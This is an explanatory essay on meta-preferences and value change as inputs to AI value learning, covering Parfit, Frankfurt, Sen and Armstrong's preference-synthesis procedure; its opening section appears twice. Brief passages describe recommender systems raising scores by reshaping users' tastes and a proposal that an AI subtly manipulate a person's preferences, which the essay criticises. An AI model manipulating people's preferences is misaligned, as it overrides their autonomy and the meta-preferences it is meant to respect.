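# Meta-preferences about value change as an input to value learning

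## What are preferences about one's own values, and why would a value-learning system need them?

People have preferences about what their own values should become. Some want to grow more generous, and some dread losing the ideals they hold now. A preference about one's own preferences is called a meta-preference. In value learning, an AI works out what people value instead of having its goals written by hand. Some researchers have proposed that it also learn people's meta-preferences and use them to decide which changes in a person's values count as the person's own.

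In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a case that shows the difficulty. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he asks her to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age his ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

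Parfit first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), where the young man spoke only of a "later self". Parfit added the word "corrupted" in 1984, which matters because a later self could be different without being worse.

Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. An exception is a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend may refuse when he begs for one, because addiction impairs his judgement. But nothing impairs the Russian's judgement in middle age, so his wife can think she is still bound only if she thinks that the man she made the promise to is, in some sense, gone. Parfit finds this a reasonable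 thing for her to think. He holds that a person's survival over time consists in psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which come in degrees. After a large enough change, it can be more accurate to speak of a new self.

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) replied that Parfit's position is inconsistent, because he also holds that nobody can bind another person by his own promise. If the older man is so different that he cannot release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he presumably keeps some entitlement to release her. The wife has also aged by about twenty years and may be a new self too.

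This seems right to me about the promise, but it doesn't change the young man's preference. He plainly wants his future values to stay as they are, whether or not anyone is obliged to help him. Beck's argument removes an easy reason for siding with him. If the older man is a different person, the estate belongs to that person, and if he is the same person, his change of mind has to count for something.

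## What are preferences about one's own values, and why would a value-learning system need them?

People have preferences about what their own values should become. Some want to grow more generous, and others dread losing their current ideals. Preferences about one's own preferences are called meta-preferences. Some researchers who want an AI to learn what people value, rather than have its goals written by hand, have proposed that it also learn these meta-preferences and use them to decide which value changes count as the person's own.

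In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case that shows the difficulty. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man making the request as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age his ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

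In Parfit's first version of the story, *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the young man speaks only of a "later self", which could be different without being worse. Parfit added the word "corrupted", which implies that the later self is worse, in 1984.

Most people think that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. But if a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend may refuse when he begs, because addiction clouds his judgement. Nothing clouds the Russian's judgement in middle age, so his wife can think herself still bound only if she thinks that the man she made the promise to is, in some sense, gone. Parfit finds this reasonable. On his view,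 a person's survival over time consists largely in psychological links, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. After a large enough change, it can be more accurate to speak of a new self.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that Parfit's position conflicts with his own view that nobody can bind another person by his own promise. If the older man is so different that he cannot release the wife from her promise, then the younger man had no right to sign away what the older man would inherit. Beck adds that the husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories, traits and projects, so he presumably keeps some entitlement to release her. The wife is also some twenty years older, and may be a new self too.

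Beck's reply seems sound about the promise, but it doesn't change the young man's preference. He clearly wants his future values to stay as they are, whether or not anyone is obliged to help him. Beck's reply does remove an easy reason for siding with him, because if the older man is a different person, the estate belongs to that person, and if he is the same man, his change of mind has to count for something.

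### Learning values from behaviour

Value learning means having an AI infer what people value from evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method, the researcher records what a person does, assumes that the person acts rationally, and searches for a reward function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher meaning better) that would explain the behaviour. Some versions assume only "noisy" rationality, meaning that the person tends to pick the better option. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) connects the method to revealed preference, the idea in economics that choices show what people prefer.

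Suppose an AI steward has kept the Russian's papers since his youth. He gives his land away in his twenties and tries to get it back in middle age. If the steward fits a single reward function to the whole record, it has to treat one of these acts as a mistake. Assuming he is rational doesn't settle which one, because each act made sense given his values at the time. If the steward instead lets the reward function change over the years, both acts fit, but it will serve whatever values he holds when he gives the orders, which is what he was trying to prevent as a young man.

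The record does contain a clue, because a man who trusted his later judgement would have had no reason to put the document out of his own reach. But a system can use that clue only if its model of the man can include preferences about changes in his own values. Otherwise, it would treat the extra clause as a drafting oddity.

### Preferences about preferences

The best-known account of meta-preferences comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He cares most about second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

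He illustrates this with two drug addicts who have the same physical condition. The unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. He always takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thinks that by identifying with the desire to abstain, the man has made it "more truly his own" and can meaningfully describe the craving as a force other than himself. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Records of what the two men consume would look identical.

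A second-order volition need not be wise. Frankfurt allows that a person may form one capriciously, and that people can be conflicted or deceive themselves about their higher-order desires, just as they can about first-order ones. Critics have also objected that a desire about desires is only another desire, which would itself need endorsement.

Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen took up the idea in the 1970s. In *Preference among Preferences* (1974), Jeffrey treated the addict's trouble as having preferences that she does not prefer to have. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that a single ranking of options is too limited to describe people who act from commitment as well as self-interest, and that economists need "metarankings", or rankings of rankings.

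Sen's step makes it harder to infer preferences from choices, and Silva-Leander works out how much harder in *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2011). He gives each person two rankings of the same options, one self-centred and one reasoned. (He assumes that members of a group share the reasoned ranking, so his meta-preferences are narrower than Frankfurt's.) With two options, x and y, each ranking can favour x, favour y or be indifferent, which makes nine combinations. The person chooses x over y in three of them, when both rankings favour x or when either one favours x and the other is indifferent. An observer of the choice cannot tell which of the three produced it.

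Silva-Leander's model still supports a weaker inference, that someone who chooses x over y does not strictly prefer y on either ranking. But this depends on the assumption that a person whose rankings clash will choose both options. The unwilling addict cannot both take the drug and abstain. He takes it, which is the opposite of what his meta-preference favors. To learn what he would stand by, a system would need other evidence, such as what he says, what he regrets, and what he does to limit his own future choices.

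### Preferences about change

Frankfurt's unwilling addict objects to a desire he has now, whereas the young Russian is content with his present desires and worries about his future self. A preference about value change, meaning a preference about how one's values should or should not change over time, is therefore a special kind of meta-preference. Frankfurt's central concept, the second-order volition, doesn't quite cover it, because he holds that nobody can coherently want a desire to be his will unless he already has that desire. A miser who would like to become generous but has never felt a generous impulse has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

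The miser wants to change, and Parfit gives a fuller example of such a wish. He imagines hypnosis that would rid him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the person who woke up, but he thinks the improvement would be well worth it.

Other people, like the Russian, are averse to a change in their values. Parfit says that he would greatly regret ceasing to love the people he now loves, even if it happened gradually. He would also regret having his strongest aims replaced by others, partly because he cares now about achieving the present ones. A man with only this last reason might dread losing his socialism because the peasants would then lose the land. For him the legal document is enough, and once it is secure he can let his ideals go. But the Russian says his ideals are part of who he is, so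 no arrangement about the land would be enough for him. A system that confused these two reasons would protect the ideals of someone who cared only about the land, or secure the land for someone who also wanted to keep his ideals.

Some people care mainly about how their values change. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for preferences about how preferences are formed. A religious believer might accept that years of study could end her faith but be horrified at the thought of a drug doing the same. Her preference is about the process rather than the outcome, so a system that recorded only which outcomes she likes would miss it. It also covers changes she has never thought of, whereas the Russian's plea covers only the one he foresaw.

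These preferences let us define three kinds of value change. An *endorsed revision* is a change that the person approves of, by some stated standard of approval. *Drift* is a change that happens without such approval. *Manipulation* is a change that another agent causes in a way the person has not accepted or would not accept.

The phrase "by some stated standard" matters because the same change can be classified differently under different standards. By the young Russian's standard, the fading of his ideals is drift. The middle-aged man may call it an endorsed revision if he thinks he has learned something about land and money that a student could not know. Nobody manipulates him in Parfit's story, but if a steward had spent ten years telling him frightening tales about the peasants so that he would keep the estate, the same change would count as manipulation, unless he had somehow agreed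 to the treatment.

Franklin and colleagues point out that recommender systems infer what users like from what they click on, but that behaviour also shapes preferences, so a system that steers clicks can end up changing tastes. They conclude that any attempt to build an AI that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences is futile unless its designers recognise that the AI can change those preferences. A system scored on how well it satisfies preferences can raise its score by making people easier to satisfy. The paper is a call for research and reports no experiment, so it doesn't settle how large the effect is in practice.

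### Who sets the standard?

Many theorists in philosophy and economics say that serving someone's interests means respecting their idealised preferences, the ones they would have after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. An AI that took this approach could judge a change in someone's values by whether it brings them closer to what they would want under those conditions. It would not need to consult their meta-preferences, meaning what they actually want about their own values.

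Franklin and colleagues, who include Stuart Armstrong, argue that defining a person's best interests by what they would want after informed reflection, free of pressure, only hides the meta-preferences. Favoring those conditions is itself a preference about how one's preferences should be formed, and somebody could reject it. They write that it is quite possible for people to feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional and dynamic parts of their lives, and they cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A theorist who insists on calm reflection is therefore already favoring one meta-preference over others, and the definition of a person's best interests depends on that person's meta-preferences.

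The argument shows that somebody has to choose the ideal conditions, and that first-order preferences alone don't determine which ones, but not that the person concerned should be the one to choose. A defender of idealised preferences can say that full information is one of the ideal conditions whether or not anyone likes it, because a desire that rests on a false belief is aimed at something that isn't there. That defence is fairly strong for information and much weaker for calm. To reach their conclusion, Franklin and colleagues also need the premise that people have authority over what counts as their own good. The premise is attractive, and Armstrong's proposal for combining a person's preferences and meta-preferences into one utility function relies on something like it.

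They also say in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order preference. So a system learning the Russian's wishes would need to learn how strong they were as well as what they were.

Franklin and colleagues rely mostly on existing guidance to distinguish permissible change from manipulation. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited AI systems from using subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in ways that cause harm. The philosopher Ben Colburn holds that such covert influence violates autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the preferences it gives them. On his account, induced addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are fine. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective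 choice. The paper concludes from these sources that there is strong reason to prefer methods of change that are not manipulative, are meant to serve the person's best interests and help with their goals.

This is a claim about which preferences people *ought* to have about change, and these can differ from the ones they do have. For example, Parfit's hypnosis does not engage his capacity for reflective choice while it works, so it seems to fail Sunstein's test. Yet Parfit would welcome the result, and if he had booked the session himself, it would be an endorsed revision by his own standard. One could repair the test by applying it to the moment when he agreed to the hypnosis instead of the moment when it changed him. But then his preferences about change would again determine which changes pass, and a value-learning system has to find out what those preferences are.

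The young Russian knew which change he feared, said so, and put it in a legal document, but his wife still had to decide whether to follow the wishes of his younger or older self. Most people leave much less evidence of what they want. Once a system has learned preferences like his, can it use them to separate the revisions a person endorses from drift and manipulation, or are they as ambiguous as the preferences they are supposed to clarify?

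## How does Armstrong's preference synthesis use meta-preferences?

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a procedure that combines one person's conflicting preferences, including their meta-preferences, into a single utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. He published versions of this preference synthesis in 2016, 2018 and 2019. In the 2016 version, meta-preferences overrode every preference below them, but by 2019 they only made other preferences stronger or weaker, so a strong enough desire could still affect the result despite a meta-preference against it.

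### Letting people decide what counts as a bias

In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), Armstrong started from behaviour that doesn't fit the usual model of true preferences plus random error. People put off tasks they would prefer to get on with. Some have prejudices they wish they didn't. Young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age, which is a general form of the Russian's worry. In such cases, an AI could treat either what people do or what they say as their true preference. Armstrong's example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI assumes the person knows her own reward function and tries to help her maximise it. If she doesn't know it, he argued, nothing in the method favours her words over her actions.

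Armstrong proposed starting from the preferences that a person's behaviour suggests and correcting them with a bias term. Only her higher-order preferences determine that term, so an influence counts as a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. For example, she might not want worry to affect her decisions, or she might want to be consistent over time and fail. A smoker who doesn't object to her smoking at any level has no bias to correct, however bad smoking is for her.

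Higher-order preferences can conflict with each other too. Armstrong retold a joke in which Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress comes back to say there is also cherry, he replies that in that case he'll have the blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like this, so they have a meta-preference that the options they don't take should not affect their choice. But a polite guest may take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and which slice that is depends on the slices he leaves. If he is happy with his manners, he has a third-level preference for exempting the polite choice from the general rule.

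In this version, higher-level preferences always overrode lower-level ones. Armstrong didn't see how to weigh the levels against each other, though he saw a reason to: avoiding procrastination is good, but perhaps not if it takes away too much of a person's imagination. He also worried about manipulation. An AI could avoid influencing the evidence by using only the person's behaviour over the past year, but that behaviour reveals only some of her meta-preferences. If the AI asks about the rest, its choice of questions can shape her answers. He still hoped that an AI might one day resolve the problem of changing preferences by formalising people's higher-order preferences about the changes.

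### Weights and endorsements

Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) describes a way to weigh a person's values. A value is any statement the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon". The AI estimates two quantities for each value. The *weight*, from 0 to 100, is how strongly the person holds it. The *endorsement*, from −1 to 1, is how much holding that value means disapproving or approving of something else, either a reward (here, a score for one aspect of the outcome) or another value. A meta-value is a value with a positive or negative endorsement of other values.

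His example is someone who likes bacon and also wants to stay slim. The bacon reward is 1 if he always indulges and 0 if he never does, and the slimness reward is the reverse. To find how much each reward should count, the AI multiplies the weight of every value by its endorsement of that reward and adds up the results:

importance of reward R = max(0, sum over all values v of weight(v) × endorsement(v, R))

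The final function is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its importance. The importance of a reward can't fall below zero, because not wanting something differs from wanting its opposite. Armstrong explained this to a confused reader by contrasting "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". A man who strongly holds the last preference should get an AI that ignores his weight, but without the floor at zero he could get one that makes him fat.

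Meta-values act one step earlier, on the weights of other values. The AI puts all the values in some order and works through them. Each value starts with its original weight, and the values before it add to that weight or subtract from it:

adjusted weight(v) = max(0, weight(v) + sum over values u before v of adjusted weight(u) × endorsement(u, v))

One of Armstrong's meta-values, "Short-term values are less important", has an endorsement of −1 for the bacon value. He gives no weights, so this example assumes 50 for bacon, 35 for slimness and 50 for the meta-value, and starts with a milder endorsement of −0.4. If the AI processes the meta-value before bacon, the weight of bacon falls to 50 − (0.4 × 50) = 30. If it processes bacon first, the weight stays at 50 because the meta-value comes too late to change it. Armstrong averages over every order, and the meta-value precedes bacon in half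 of them.

| | Endorsement of −0.4 | Endorsement of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacon's weight if the meta-value comes first | 30 | 0 |
| Bacon's weight if bacon comes first | 50 | 50 |
| Average over all orders | 40 | 25 |

Mild disapproval leaves bacon ahead of slimness, and full disapproval puts slimness ahead. But the preference with the smaller weight can still affect what the man does. Suppose he eats bacon on a share x of days, and each additional day of bacon or of restraint adds less reward than the one before. If the bacon reward is 1 − (1 − x)² and the slimness reward is 1 − x², the best x is bacon's share of the combined weight. He would eat bacon on 59% of days with no meta-value, 53% with mild disapproval and 42% with full disapproval.

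Armstrong averaged over orders because values can refer to each other in a circle, and averaging gives an answer without anyone having to rank them. But bacon comes first in half of the orders, so a single meta-value can never remove more than half of its weight, even if the man regards his taste for bacon as completely alien. The result also depends on how finely the AI divides up what he thinks. If it records the same disapproval as two separate statements, each strong enough on its own to cancel bacon's weight, bacon comes first in only a third of the orders and its weight falls to about 17.

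Some arbitrariness is acceptable on Armstrong's terms, because he wanted an adequate synthesis and distrusted elegant ones. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* defines a synthesis as adequate if it is not disastrous by the person's current values, and if every strong value or meta-value strongly influences it unless the person's other values strongly oppose that influence. A cap of one half seems hard to reconcile with the second condition when someone wholly rejects one of his own desires.

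The 2018 version also had to cover questions the person has never considered. Armstrong added liposuction to the example, which would let the man have both bacon and a slim figure. The man will oppose it if he first hears of it in a sentence that begins "lazy people can cheat by", but not if the sentence begins "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong proposed averaging the weight the man would give the issue over many imagined futures in which his values develop naturally, without undue influence from the AI. He said the exact definition of those futures was vitally important but not yet established.

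### The 2019 procedure

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong set the imagined futures aside and tried to capture what a person prefers at one moment, or over a short period around it. The work has two parts, finding the person's preferences and combining them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the agenda, he said that people have strong opinions about how to combine preferences, but that finding them matters more because it determines what the AI has to combine.

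Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's preferences, so Armstrong looks for them in people's mental models. A partial preference is a comparison of two situations inside such a model, with everything else held constant, for example "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged". Its weight is its strength relative to the person's other preferences. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as the person's real preferences is a normative assumption, meaning one that can't be derived from the facts about behaviour.

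The AI must also work out what the person's thoughts refer to, and Armstrong suggests that it do so by finding what those thoughts help to predict. If some pattern of brain activity means "rabbit", the pattern should help the AI predict that there is a rabbit nearby, or that the person is about to talk about one.

**One-step hypotheticals.** Most of a person's preferences aren't in her mind at any given moment, so the AI needs to know what she would say if someone asked. But asking can create new preferences. Armstrong's solution is the one-step hypothetical, a short imagined question that reveals a preference while disturbing the person as little as possible. The question can be strange, such as one that asks her to imagine that she and her family are in space, but it can't include a long description that could sway her. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such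 as what to do if plants were conscious, because the usual associations of a word like "plant" become unreliable there.

This restriction strongly affects preferences about value change, because many of them are conditional. For example, someone may want to adopt any value she hears a convincing argument for. Armstrong accepts such a preference only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate her could meet the condition. Otherwise the AI could use the preference to justify the long persuasion that one-step hypotheticals rule out. He also gives conditional preferences more weight if they fit a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be.

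The rule is a sensible defence against manipulation, but it seems to exclude the religious believer who could accept losing her faith through years of study, because years of study are not a short stream of information. Her preference is still the kind that would help an AI distinguish changes she endorses from those she doesn't.

**Generalising and adding.** Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all possible situations. A fear of being mugged might become a general aversion to pain, violence and theft. Meta-preferences can already help at this stage. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what bias is, and the AI can use that idea to sort her preferences.

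Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could do the generalising. One reader, who valued positive conscious experiences, replied that this was far from possible because they had no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. Armstrong answered that this problem belonged to the earlier stage, where the AI works out what people's concepts refer to. He agreed that machine learning was not yet up to it, which makes finding preferences even harder than it first looked.

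The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale, because utility functions have no natural unit. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had found no ideal way to do this, and that he was using a rule that gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. The AI multiplies each scaled preference by its weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in compromise, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

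Armstrong treats identity preferences, which are preferences about oneself, separately from preferences about the world. Wanting to understand black holes is an identity preference, while wanting somebody to understand them is a preference about the world. He thinks identity preferences are more fragile, so by default the AI combines them with a smoothed minimum instead of a sum, which gives most of the influence to whichever preference is doing worst. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and to be a loyal friend. A sum rates scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the same as 0.5 and 0.5, but a smoothed minimum strongly favours the balanced pair. The young Russian regards his ideals as essential to him, so under this rule a gain in some other quality, such as prudence, would not easily make up for losing them.

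The AI combines a person's meta-preferences by the same weighing method and uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. If a man wants to be more generous, the AI gives his generous preferences more weight.

The utility function describes the man at one time, so his wish to become generous makes the function more generous immediately, whether or not he ever changes. Similarly, the Russian's wish was about his middle age, but the procedure turns it into extra weight for the ideals he already has. That may be a good way to serve him as a young man, but it doesn't yet determine what an AI should do when he is forty-five and disagrees.

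Armstrong now requires a fixed order instead of averaging over orders. Each meta-preference can refer only to preferences below it. Without a fixed order, the calculation may have nowhere to start. Suppose a man thinks he should care less about consistency when his feelings are strong, and less about his feelings when they are inconsistent. The AI can't settle how much either should count until it has settled the other. With a fixed order, the meta-preference in the bacon example always comes first. If the rest of the 2018 arithmetic stays the same, mild disapproval cuts bacon's weight to 30, and the man eats it on about 46% of days.

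Higher-order preferences no longer automatically override lower-order ones. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. If a meta-preference of weight 10 fully opposes a desire of weight 80, the desire still has a weight of 70.

The 2019 rule works well for love but less well for Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Suppose his craving has a weight of 80, his desire to abstain has 40, and his meta-preference against the craving has 30. The meta-preference lowers the craving to 50, which is still above 40, so the AI mostly helps him get the drug. On Frankfurt's view, the desire to abstain is more truly his own, however weak it is. The 2016 rule would favor that desire, but it would also let a passing thought about one's character override a lifelong love. The 2019 rule avoids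 that problem but lets a strong enough craving win even when the addict rejects it.

Much depends on what the weights measure. Armstrong wants them to reflect the person's own exchange rate between preferences. If asked briefly and calmly, the addict might say that he would give up a great deal to be rid of the craving, and that answer would count for more than how he feels when he wants the drug. But then the result depends heavily on when he is asked.

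In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong works through the calculation for an imaginary robot that sorts "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes) into bins as they arrive on a conveyor belt. Its preferences about where objects should go are somewhat inconsistent, and their weights depend on how the question is phrased. When Armstrong combines them without meta-preferences, he gets odd results, including positive scores for bleggs on part of the belt.

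Armstrong then adds a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Its weight is small compared with the rewards from the belt, but it removes those rewards completely because a meta-preference acts on the weights of the preferences that produced the rewards, and those weights are small too. Another meta-preference, for treating bleggs and rubes symmetrically, brings the two sets of weights closer together but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

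The example makes the rules easier to criticise, which was one of its purposes. It is weak evidence that the rules suit people, because Armstrong invented the robot after finding no agent in the machine-learning literature that was transparent enough.

People can also have meta-preferences about how an AI should combine their preferences. For instance, a philosopher might want her higher-order preferences to count for more. The AI uses the standard method to combine the highest level of these preferences, and the result determines how it combines the next level down.

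The toy robot has a meta-preference for discounting any preference whose weight varies a lot between phrasings. Armstrong blends the discounted result with the standard one, using the weight of this meta-preference for the first and a separate weight for the second. The robot's own preferences don't supply that second weight, so a designer has to choose it, and the choice determines how much influence people have over the procedure that interprets them.

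Armstrong also lets these meta-preferences change how the AI combines preferences, but not specify the form of the result. For example, "simple preferences should get extra weight" is allowed, but "the final utility function should be simple" is not. This rules out preferences that some people sincerely hold. In the 2018 post, he described admirers of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, who would strongly prefer a pure version to one with 0.01% of something else mixed in. A weighted sum can't give them nearly all of what they want, because they object to the mixing itself.

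The last safeguard, against disastrous results, is partly automatic. If a bad extrapolation from someone's preferences about pain and autonomy pointed towards killing everyone, her strong preference against this would push the result back. Some worries, however, can't be expressed as partial preferences, such as the fear of a world that looks irresistible but is terrible. Armstrong wants a small set of criteria for such worries kept outside the synthesis, which people or an AI could use to check the result. He warns designers to distinguish their own criteria from those of the person whose values they are synthesising, and to be aware when they override hers.

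Armstrong also expects that the details of the procedure won't matter much. He told the Future of Life Institute that a 45–55 mix of two moral theories would lead to a very different future from a 50–50 mix, but that most people would judge the two futures about equally good. If small changes led to disaster, he would take this as a sign that the whole approach had gone wrong.

Armstrong's main argument for optimism is that a smart AI could recognise any failure that people could recognise. If an AI thought of ending all human interaction to spare people pain, it would know that most people don't want total loneliness. A reader objected that the synthesis and the AI were separate, so the AI's intelligence was no evidence that the synthesis worked. Armstrong answered that he was defending only approximations, meaning that an AI that aims at a good definition of a person's preferences can avoid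 terrible outcomes even if it calculates those preferences badly. He said that whether the definition is good is a separate question that needed more research.

Armstrong expects the procedure to filter out preferences that rest on false beliefs, but he accepts that, even with these checks, a bigoted or selfish person would get a bigoted or selfish utility function. In the comments on an earlier sketch, *A theory of human values* (2019), a critic worried that the scheme would lock in people's values too early, because it relies on each person's own meta-preferences to determine their values. The critic would have worried less if the person were someone like the philosopher William MacAskill.

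### People who reject the result

A fixed order prevents preferences from referring to each other in a circle, but a preference can also refer to itself. For example, "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised" is a simple meta-preference. An AI that follows it would reduce the preference's weight, perhaps to zero. With the weight at zero, the AI has no reason to penalise simple meta-preferences and should restore the weight, but then it has a reason to reduce the weight again.

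A reader of *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested stacking values in levels, where each level endorses or opposes only the one beneath it, and tracking how the weights change as levels are added. If the weights settle, the AI uses the resulting values. If they keep alternating between odd and even levels, the AI has at least found a contradiction. Armstrong thought that formal puzzles like this were probably solvable.

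Armstrong was more concerned about an ordinary human reaction. If an AI tells people what they really prefer, many will disagree, partly because the AI said it. Their preference amounts to rejecting whatever values the AI computes for them, so no output can satisfy it. Armstrong thinks almost everyone has this preference to some degree. He told the Future of Life Institute that he considered it a perfectly fine meta-preference but had no way of capturing it within his system. This and how to allow for moral improvement were his two greatest conceptual worries.

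In 2018 Armstrong suggested that if a person would object equally to every result, the AI could ignore the objection. This makes sense mathematically, because an equal penalty on every option doesn't change which option is best. If she would object more to some results than to others, the AI could treat the difference as one more thing to trade off. But she may say no either because an AI produced the result or because the result is wrong about her, so an AI that discounted her objection would discard some of the best available evidence of its own errors.

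By 2019 Armstrong saw the reaction as an objection to how the values arrived, and not necessarily to the values themselves. He therefore suggested that the AI make a first version and refine it with the person. He added that if people were confident that the utility function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it. When a reader asked why anyone would want that, Armstrong replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, and that someone who hears what her true preferences are will insist that they are subtly different. The reader proposed letting her make the changes, since she might learn in time that being capricious with her AI didn't serve her well, whereas finding out about the manipulation could make her rebel even more.

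The reader seems to have the stronger argument here. Someone who rejects any values that others impose on her has in effect said in advance that she would not accept this change. So the change would count as manipulation, and the AI would be overriding one of the meta-preferences that the procedure is meant to respect.

### How much should people design by hand?

Charlie Steiner, who describes himself as extremely sympathetic to Armstrong's aims, made a broader criticism in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). He appealed to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that rely on large amounts of computation tend to beat methods full of human insight. In image recognition, for example, researchers designed features by hand for years, but much bigger models with almost no such features did better. Steiner thought Armstrong's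 agenda was still mainly a list of parts that humans had designed and could understand. He compared it to drawing the blueprint for a dam before learning how steel, concrete and water behave.

He also suspected that much of the difficulty lay in steps Armstrong described briefly. To extract a partial preference, an AI needs to know the mental model the person was using when she expressed it, and this may require a general ability to interpret people as having beliefs and desires. He had similar doubts about meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each extra level of reasoning about reasoning made him trust the result less. He traced the problem to the design, in which the AI collects separate short answers from people who, in effect, don't remember the previous question, without building an explicit model of the person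 that could keep her answers consistent.

Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that the bitter lesson applied to problems with a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or classifying an image, where researchers can adjust a method and see whether it does better. Nobody has the correct answer for what a person values, so data can't reveal that a synthesis has oversimplified their preferences. He added constraints by hand to prevent that kind of disaster, and he didn't think more data could replace them.

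This is a good defence of the second half of his programme, where the AI combines preferences, but a weaker one of the first half. That is because a theory of what someone is thinking makes predictions, as his rabbit test shows, so large models with plenty of data might well do better there than hand-designed methods. Armstrong came close to conceding this in another exchange, where he said he could believe that the methods that recognise cat pictures might also learn how people interpret each other, given suitable training data.

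Armstrong's defence doesn't address Steiner's worry about meta-preferences, however. Steiner worries that the AI will correctly understand what people say about their own reasoning and do what they ask, not that it will misunderstand them. Armstrong's protections, which are the fixed default method, the limits on what meta-preferences can change and the checks at the end, should stop the worst cases. They also give the person's meta-preferences less control than the procedure first seems to offer, because the designers decide in advance how much those preferences can change.

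Steiner had also argued, in a comment on the agenda, that people don't have "actual preferences" for an AI to discover. People are clusters of atoms, and preferences appear only in somebody's model of them, so once designers have chosen a model and a procedure, there is nothing else to check the result against. Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. He preferred to say that people lack consistent preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

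### The move to concept extrapolation

When Armstrong published the agenda, he gave the whole approach at least a 10% chance of being possible, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other approaches. By September 2022, when he was interviewed on the AXRP podcast (*Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*), he was working at a company called Aligned AI on a problem the agenda had left open. He had said in 2019 that contradictory, changeable or manipulable values were relatively easy to deal with. The hard part, he said, was that people's values are underdefined, because they depend on concepts that stop being well defined in unfamiliar situations.

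Concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly when the world, or one's understanding of it, changes. Suppose an AI learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. It can't tell whether its goal concerns the faces or the writing, because the two always match in its training data. If it later becomes able to change the writing, the two may no longer match. Armstrong's group wanted the AI to notice this and generate several candidate versions of its goal, and they published a benchmark to test whether AIs can do this.

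Armstrong's favourite human example of this kind of extension is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase didn't intend that result, but he thinks the path is fairly direct. Extension matters for the generous man as much as for the pictures. In a world where nobody is poor, an AI would have to work out what the man would count as generous before it could give the right preferences more weight.

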